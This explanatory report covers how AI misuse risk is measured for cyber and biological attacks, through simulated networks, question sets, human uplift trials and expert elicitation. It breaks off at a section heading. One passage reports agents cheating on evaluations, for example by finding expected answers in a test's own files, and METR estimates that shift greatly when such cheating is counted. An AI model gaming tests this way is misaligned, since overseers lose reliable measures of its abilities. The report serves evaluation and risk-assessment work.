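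When an agent stalls, the cause may be unclear. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. AISI could not tell from this progress alone whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Evaluators could investigate by starting a fresh agent just before that step, as in the milestone method. If the fresh agent succeeded, a lack of skill would be the less likely explanation.

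### How the computing budget changes the score

Evaluators measure an agent's budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, even for the models that finish most of their runs at 100 million.

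Mythos Preview was still gaining steps when it reached 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps is a lower bound. More tokens don't help every model equally. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but it averaged only 11 steps at the 100-million-token limit.

A single low limit can also hide progress from one generation of models to the next. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones, and found that newer models usually achieve more with large budgets. They recommend publishing a curve of performance at each budget. In their view, results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, and results at low budgets indicate what people with fewer resources could do.

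For network attacks, however, the high end may already be affordable. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An assessor modelling a hobbyist should therefore be cautious about assuming a small budget. Access to the model may limit a hobbyist more than cost does. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

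### What counts as success, and what the range leaves out

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in the test's own files. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. The research non-profit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of long tasks to estimate its time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, though METR considers the second figure well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of a run, as well as its score, before they treat a completed step as evidence of skill.

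Even an honest completion of The Last Ones is easier than an attack on a well-run company. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. There are no defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that the attack can be completed, which may not be true on a real network. AISI concludes only that models which finish the range can attack small, poorly defended networks once they have access.

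Other tests fill some of these gaps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes several ranges with defences on some machines. Its agents completed a fair share of the tasks, but they set off warnings when faced with defences and struggled with long sequences after breaking in, and their results varied greatly from run to run. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A high completion rate on The Last Ones is therefore best used as an estimate for one part of an attack on a weak target.

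### Question sets for biology

A language model can't do laboratory work by itself, so evaluators test its biology skills mostly by asking it questions, whereas they can test its hacking skills by running it as an agent on a simulated network. The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio benchmark on which Anthropic reported that Claude models had surpassed experts.

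The test covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions concern knowledge that could be used for both legitimate research and misuse, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts wrote and reviewed them. A related set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, contains similar questions about organisms that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons.

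Of the five stages in OpenAI's list, these questions come closest to magnification (producing more of a biological agent) and any laboratory work involved in acquisition. They don't cover ideation, formulation or release. Even for laboratory work, they test advice but don't test tacit knowledge or whether a beginner would know what to ask.

The version of the test matters too, because scores on the full set and on its text-only subset aren't interchangeable. Of the 279 questions in the full set, 172 require images, and *Beam Model Technical Report* uses only the other 107. That subset doesn't test whether a model can interpret a picture of an experiment, and a picture may be all that a confused beginner can give the model.

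Experts answered only 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly, so a model that scores higher has unusual knowledge. But that model could still get three in four questions wrong. A beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong may gain little from the right ones.

For the same reason, evaluators can't insert a score on the test directly into a chain of conditional probabilities. If a laboratory stage presents five problems and a model has a 40% chance of solving each, a user who has to get all five right the first time has about a 1% chance of completing the stage. A user who can recognise a failure and try three independent answers to each problem has about a 30% chance. The second figure would be lower if the model repeated the same mistake, and either figure could be higher if the user had some training. Evaluators have to include people in the test to find out where between such figures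 a real person would fall.

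## Measuring uplift with human participants

An uplift trial works like a trial of a new medicine. Researchers recruit people whose skills resemble those of the threat actor, randomly choose who gets the AI model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose the model might also be better with computers or more determined, and researchers couldn't separate the model's help from the participants' own ability.

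The control group can usually use the internet but not an LLM. This is harder to arrange now that search engines show AI-written answers above their results. In the large hands-on trial introduced earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, researchers blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI. Such use makes a model look less helpful than it is, although excluding those four people did not change the researchers' conclusions.

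The choice of control also determines what the trial measures. Anthropic measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. A developer can instead compare its new model with one that is already public, which shows how much the release would add to the existing risk. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second can miss a gradual increase in uplift. If each of ten successive models were 10% more helpful than the one before, small trials would probably miss each gain, even though the last model would be about 2.6 times as helpful as the starting point.

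Developers usually give participants a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The public version may refuse to help with a dangerous task, so a trial of it would measure the combined effect of the model's capabilities and its refusals. A trial without safeguards avoids mixing the two, but it overstates what an ordinary user of the public version would gain.

Finally, specialists grade the work without knowing which participants had the model. They usually score each stage separately. In OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, participants who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that followed from it, because their own plan could never have reached those steps.

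### Ratios, percentage points and critical failures

Researchers can express the same result in several ways, and the choice affects how alarming it looks. If a model raises a group's average from 10% to 20%, that is a twofold increase and a gain of ten percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is the same gain in points but only a 1.2-fold increase.

If the figures are chances of carrying out an attack, the ratio is the more useful measure, because doubling the chance of success doubles the expected number of successful attacks. But the ratio is unstable when the control group's score is low, because a slight error in that score changes the ratio greatly. The ratio also has a ceiling, because nobody can score above 100%. If the control group scores 25%, no model can produce more than fourfold uplift.

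Most trials of written plans report marks rather than chances of success. A plan can earn 95% of the marks and still contain one mistake that would ruin the project. Graders therefore also count critical failures, which are errors that would each prevent success on their own.

Someone who follows a plan with four critical failures exactly as written will fail, just like someone whose plan has seven. Having fewer failures helps only if people can notice and correct mistakes along the way. With a 50% chance of catching each one, they would get past all seven about 0.8% of the time and all four about 6% of the time.

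### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly explain it. Only the biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, so their larger gain doesn't show that expertise makes a model more useful.

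In the magnification and formulation stages, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it, which the averages did not show. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten, its threshold for greater concern, and found more of them in the GPT-4 groups for almost every question, but those differences were not significant either. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

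RAND reported a similar experiment in the same year, using models from the summer of 2023. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without an LLM, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, RAND could easily have missed a moderate effect.

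Anthropic's acquisition-planning trials, in which Claude 4 models clearly improved people's plans, were small as well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic hired eight to ten participants per group through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The institute listed no human trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial results eighteen months earlier.

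*Claude 4*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the models, gives average scores for May 2025 of 25% in the control group and 63% in the group with Claude Opus 4, a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic judged this "sufficiently close" to the 2.8-fold cut-off it had set, which contributed to its decision to activate stronger safeguards.

With a control score of 25%, the cut-off corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group missed it by seven points, about as much as one unusually good or bad plan can shift an average of ten. Anthropic gave each group's score a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If these margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, though both averages are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. It was therefore sensible to treat a near miss as a possible pass. A higher cut-off would have made little sense in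 this trial because, as *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* notes, fivefold uplift from 25% would require a score of 125%.

Even with the higher scores, the plans were not ready to use. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that risk had risen substantially in certain parts of the acquisition process, but that both Claude 4 models still made critical errors that would have stopped many actors. In a separate test with questions about biological weapons, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 gave better answers than experts to 17 of the 33 questions, compared with 18 for an earlier model. Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable, but the contrast with the plans' higher scores suggests that a model's answers to set questions may not track how much it helps people.

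By 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the company's assessments now focus on whether models can replace or accelerate experts. This change affects who takes part in the trials. For its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model and its risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders checked it for 18 possible critical failures.

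| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, and the actual average was well above that. The best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic added that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

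The table also shows how noisy these trials are. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the difference could easily come from the participants or the conditions, since each group had only ten people and the earlier trial allowed four days for the work rather than three.

The agent made slightly fewer critical errors than the biologists who used the same model. In Project Fetch, people supplied what the model lacked, but here they seem to have added little. If that is generally true of written work, a trial can understate how much an agent would help someone who hands it the whole task.

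In a second trial for the same system card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also saw the model elaborate on unworkable ideas without challenging them. This is a particular problem for users who can't judge an idea themselves, because the added detail may only make them more confident in it.

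Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, working with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial, reported in July 2026, with 527 non-experts and an unnamed pre-release model. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans. Some people planned with the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The researchers counted uplift only if a score improved both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

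By that standard, they found material uplift only for radiological plans. After they trained the model further and updated its content filter, they repeated the test and uplift no longer exceeded their limits. In biology, graders rated the instructions behind 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, but the plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. As with question sets, good instructions were not enough for uplift.

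The strict rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day's work. Requiring improvement in plans written from scratch as well protects the radiological result from this problem.

A null result can easily be taken as reassurance, as happened with a much smaller trial in *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection. Twenty people wrote laboratory protocols with either Reflection's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, and graders looked for 14 features that a workable protocol should have. Reflection cited the small sample and one extreme result, and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Those problems are good reasons to say that the trial could not distinguish between the models, but they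 don't show that both are unhelpful. Showing that would require either a comparison with people who had no model or a finding that all the protocols were plainly unworkable.

### Trials of performed tasks

Some trials ask participants to do the work, or at least the parts that are safe to study, because a written plan shows only whether someone can describe it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models could use several from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across eight sets of tasks, the researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

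That figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they grow faster than accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The distinction matters more when success is common. A rise from 50% to 80% is a 1.6-fold increase in accuracy but a fourfold increase in the odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. The novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three question sets with expert scores. However, only ten people, all without a scientific background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Each of them alternated between working with and without models, which keeps differences in talent from distorting the comparison, but ten people are a narrow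 sample of novices. Another 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, which is no real difference. Both groups had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, which is where a model would have helped most. If they are right, a model's uplift at a stage depends partly on what the actor has already found. This result is less reliable than the others, however, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions.

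Unlike the developers, Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place. Nearly 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign of trouble getting around the safeguards. The models also often did better alone than novices who used them, much as the agent did in Anthropic's protocol trial.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps "script kiddies", slang for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools, with network attacks. The study divided eight simple tasks into steps and counted how many steps people completed. The 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. With the code, they completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and got further in seven of the eight tasks.

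When Che and colleagues treated each task as a separate small experiment and combined the results, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that a randomly chosen person with the code had a 59% chance of outperforming one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Eight tasks are too few to show whether the benefit would extend to other tasks. The average also doesn't show how many more people finished, because an extra step near the beginning counts as much as the last one.

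The largest published trial in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, released in February 2026. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half of them could use the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

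The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the trial provides no evidence that the models raised or lowered completion.

Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models reached that point about six days sooner on average. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from modestly reducing the chance of success to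 more than doubling it, although the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that models help.

### Why gains at single stages may not raise completion

The researchers divided the laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without. But fewer people completed the whole sequence with models than without. These findings are compatible, mainly because so few people in either group completed the sequence.

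| | Completion with internet only | Completion with models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when researchers planned the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect the difference in the first row. A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect. With so few successes, the power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion was only about 36%, so the trial would probably have missed it. For a tripling, the power was 73%. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on completion, but it is weak evidence about a moderate one.

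A single hard stage makes the problem worse. Suppose a project has three stages with success rates of 55%, 40% and 25%, so that 5.5% of people finish. If a model raises the first rate to 69%, roughly the improvement seen in growing cells, and leaves the others unchanged, 6.9% finish. In a trial with 77 people per group, that is a difference of about one person. Researchers would need roughly 4,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, but about 200 per group to detect the improvement at the first stage.

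Low power is only part of the explanation. If models had made each of the three central tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the gains had multiplied, completion would have risen almost threefold, giving 14 or 15 successes in the group with models rather than 4. The models probably helped more with some tasks than with others. The control group did better at only one of the 22 steps, the final step of assembling DNA. Models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for that task, and people who used them requested the correct materials no more often than the control group did. An average uplift per task is therefore a poor figure to use for every stage in a chain, because it may be too high for the stage that stops most people.

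The researchers argue that earlier progress still matters, since people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This is convincing if participants ran out of time, as some probably did in eight weeks, but less so if they reached a step they could not do, because more time would then only mean more failed attempts. The same doubt applies to the extra steps that Che and colleagues measured.

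The trial also did not fully test end-to-end success. Participants worked on separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. As in the milestone method, prepared starting points let researchers study later stages, but a real project would be harder.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots will help novices make biological weapons most often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of an experienced worker who can tell from subtle visual cues when a reaction is ready. A model can describe these cues, but a beginner may not recognise them. On this view, improving written advice would do little to change who can complete the work.

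Some evidence from the laboratory trial supports the objection. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they learned some skills better by watching than by reading. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without models increasingly believed they were missing out.

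Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, disputes the idea that models can't acquire this knowledge. His team designed the Virology Capabilities Test to probe hands-on knowledge, and was surprised when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to put so many scattered facts together. A model can combine the facts without that experience.

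This reply is a good one for troubleshooting, because much of an experienced colleague's help consists of guessing what went wrong, and a model can offer such guesses too. It is weaker for manual skill, which a beginner can't acquire from an explanation alone. Users also have to notice the relevant details and report them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so a model could not have spotted any visual problem that they didn't describe.

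The same trial gives a more direct reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without models succeeded. Anthropic's earlier pilot, with eight people and simpler procedures, had suggested the same. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which relies heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. People can write this knowledge down, and the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong.

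If so, later models could remove part of the barrier by making fewer mistakes, and the low completion rate would be a poor guide to what novices can do with the models of late 2026. But producing the virus was much harder than the researchers had expected, and the trial can't show how much of that difficulty was practical. An assessor therefore has reason to expect greater uplift than the trial found, but has no measurement of how much greater.

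Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier to people who already have some of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

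The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In the hacking trial, Che and colleagues found that weaker participants benefited more, closing on average 47% of the gap to the best performers. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may fail to notice mistakes outside their own field. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the benefit, but nearly all its participants were beginners. None of these trials compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a model.

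## Expert estimates where no test exists

Assessors can't test every part of an attack. Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers release a biological weapon. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that nobody can stage a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI, either. Assessors also need numbers that don't describe tasks, such as how many criminal groups will attempt an attack next year and how much each success will cost the victims, and testing a model can't supply these. Trials also measure only existing models, while assessors want to know about future ones too.

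Records of past attacks fill only some of these gaps. Estimating the chance of success at a stage requires counting failures as well as successes, but attackers publish little about their work, and what they do publish is mostly about their successes. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputations.

Where no test exists, assessors turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges from specialists. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Specialists first answer separately and give their reasons, then revise their answers after a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). The nuclear industry used elicitation in a risk assessment of five American power plants, which drew on several hundred experts over several years.

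### Four numbers and a second round

Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the scenario alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. For example, an expert might put a group's chance of passing a stage at 30%, with plausible limits of 20% and 50%, and be 80% sure of that range. The fourth number is meant to curb overconfidence, since an expert who would rather not widen the range can instead report being only 60% sure of it.

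The experts then meet to compare their answers, clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and expose weak arguments. They don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert gives a second set of estimates, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Murray and colleagues also give the experts practice questions and bring in superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to probe the experts' reasoning.

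### From a benchmark task to a stage

To estimate uplift, the experts need to know what the imagined AI model can do. Murray and colleagues describe its ability by naming the hardest benchmark task it can solve. The model is assumed to solve this task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually to fail at harder ones. The experts then estimate the chance that a particular actor with full access to the model passes a particular stage.

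The experts answer the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the assessors draw a curve through the answers. Suppose the experts say 30% for a model that can solve one-hour tasks and 50% for one that can solve five-hour tasks. The estimate for a new model that can solve three-hour tasks would then be about 40%.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, SaferAI, March 2025) describes the first small study of this kind. The study covered one stage of one scenario, in which a cybercrime group develops and deploys malicious software against a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the baseline chance of success at 25%. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions that lists the fastest human team's solving time for each. The five exercises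 in the study had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

SaferAI invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered all the questions. The organisers then removed answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

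That last range is wide mainly because the experts were split into two discussion groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest exercise, the three experts remaining in one group settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two remaining in the other both settled on 33%. The first group's answers had ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion, so talking brought its members closer together, but it did not narrow the gap between the groups. The five final answers average 48%, which none of the experts had given.

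The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that developing real malicious software is messier than solving the tidy, isolated problems in competition exercises. It also thought that few people know how to use a model well.

The groups therefore disagreed about what a benchmark result means outside the benchmark, a problem Murray and colleagues call the "inference gap". They argue that more exercises of the same kind won't close it, and that direct measurements, such as uplift trials, would help more. The experts also disagreed partly because the question didn't say how good the company's defences were, or whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or had only managed it once. The nine-in-ten rule in SaferAI's later methodology settles the second point. Some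 participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each exercise, because they saw the exercises in order of difficulty.

### Nine models of network attacks

In December 2025, SaferAI applied the full method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the assessors estimated a baseline from reports by government agencies, police forces, security companies and the press, most of them from before attackers widely adopted AI. A specialist then reviewed the figures.

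Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches mistakes. They deliberately falsified three of twelve probabilities, then sent all twelve to one reviewer with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a planted error may be easier to notice than an honest one. Reviewers who receive a finished set of figures may also keep their own estimates too close to them.

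To estimate uplift, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Even for this one scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each of these 50 estimates required four numbers and a written reason, and the experts had to go through them all again after a discussion. That comes to 400 numbers per person, which helps explain why the other 34 people declined or didn't reply.

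For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. SaferAI told the model to analyse the benchmark task, make a first estimate, check for overconfidence and then give final figures. SaferAI used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the answers. It also asked a human specialist to look for implausible values.

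The assessors then represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The benchmark results, at the top of the network, influence the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of passing each stage and the damage from a success. The network multiplies the chances of passing the individual stages together.

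The assessors turned each expert's numbers into a probability curve for every factor. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's curves and calculated the resulting annual loss. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible losses, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling.

Drawing all the values in one pass from the same expert keeps that expert's estimates paired with each other. Suppose one expert gives each of two stages a 50% chance of success and another gives each a 10% chance. Their estimates for passing both stages are 25% and 1%, which average 13%. If the computer mixed their answers at random, the average would be only 9%, because it would often pair one expert's high estimate with the other's low one.

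### Where the estimated risk rose and fell

SaferAI compared the baseline with the best AI available in late 2025 and with a hypothetical model that could solve both benchmarks used. With the late-2025 AI, the estimated annual loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Attacker's level (1 to 5) | Change in estimated loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Largest rise |
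| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Rise |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | 2 | Rise |
| Denial of service | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware, small business | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware, large business | 3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Rise |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Rise |
| State espionage | 5 | Fall |

The table shows no consistent pattern by skill, and no single factor drove the increases in every scenario. In the data-theft scenario, the estimators expected AI to lead to many more attacks but not to improve the attackers' chance of success. In the scenario with ransomware against large businesses, the estimated chance of success rose, but the estimated total loss fell because the estimators expected lower ransom payments. Estimated losses were considerably higher still for a model that could solve both benchmarks.

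The two falls need explaining, since attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. According to the simulated experts, AI might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, although top state hackers could limit the problem. SaferAI also found a technical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses.

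For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a probability curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.1 million to $13 million, which gives an average of $2.85 million. Suppose also that a simulated expert's estimate of the damage with AI is most likely $1.2 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $2 million. The most likely figure has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by more than half, to about $1.2 million.

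*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but suggests that they can help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. Even these comparisons need care, because the same narrow ranges also reduced individual factors in the scenarios for data theft, selling access and denial of service, where increases in other factors hid the effect. A scenario could therefore rank lower than another only because its baseline had a longer tail of large losses. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences stay the same, and they don't account for profits attracting more attacks.

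### Disagreements between estimators

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about the chance of passing a stage. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, while the spread in their probability estimates stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a cost has no such limit. The experts also had to imagine AI that nobody had yet seen.

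An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure of it. SaferAI checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always did, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were apparently about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it.

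A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently made without considering the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every benchmark task linked to a factor. With nine experts, one such answer can noticeably shift an average.

SaferAI also had the simulated experts estimate the small-business ransomware scenario, to compare them with the humans. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, the total would be 37 times too low. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

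Eight of the nine totals depend entirely on simulated experts, so they may all be too low, as SaferAI acknowledges. But the human figures may be too high, and no record of actual attacks shows which group was closer. The simulated experts also made a mistake in logic that the humans mostly avoided. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. (The humans saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising answers.)

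Lorenz and Fritz, who also worked on SaferAI's study, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed a simulated panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The panels' plausible ranges were less reliable, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

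Estimating one benchmark score from others like it is much easier than estimating how a criminal gang would fare with a model that doesn't exist. Lorenz and Fritz therefore also repeated both of SaferAI's studies with simulated panels. The panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities, though this doesn't show that either group is right. Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and when they reworded it, the panels gave consistent answers. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI may therefore have been about what the question meant. Finding such problems cheaply may be the best present use for simulated experts.

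### Benchmarks that don't match the stage

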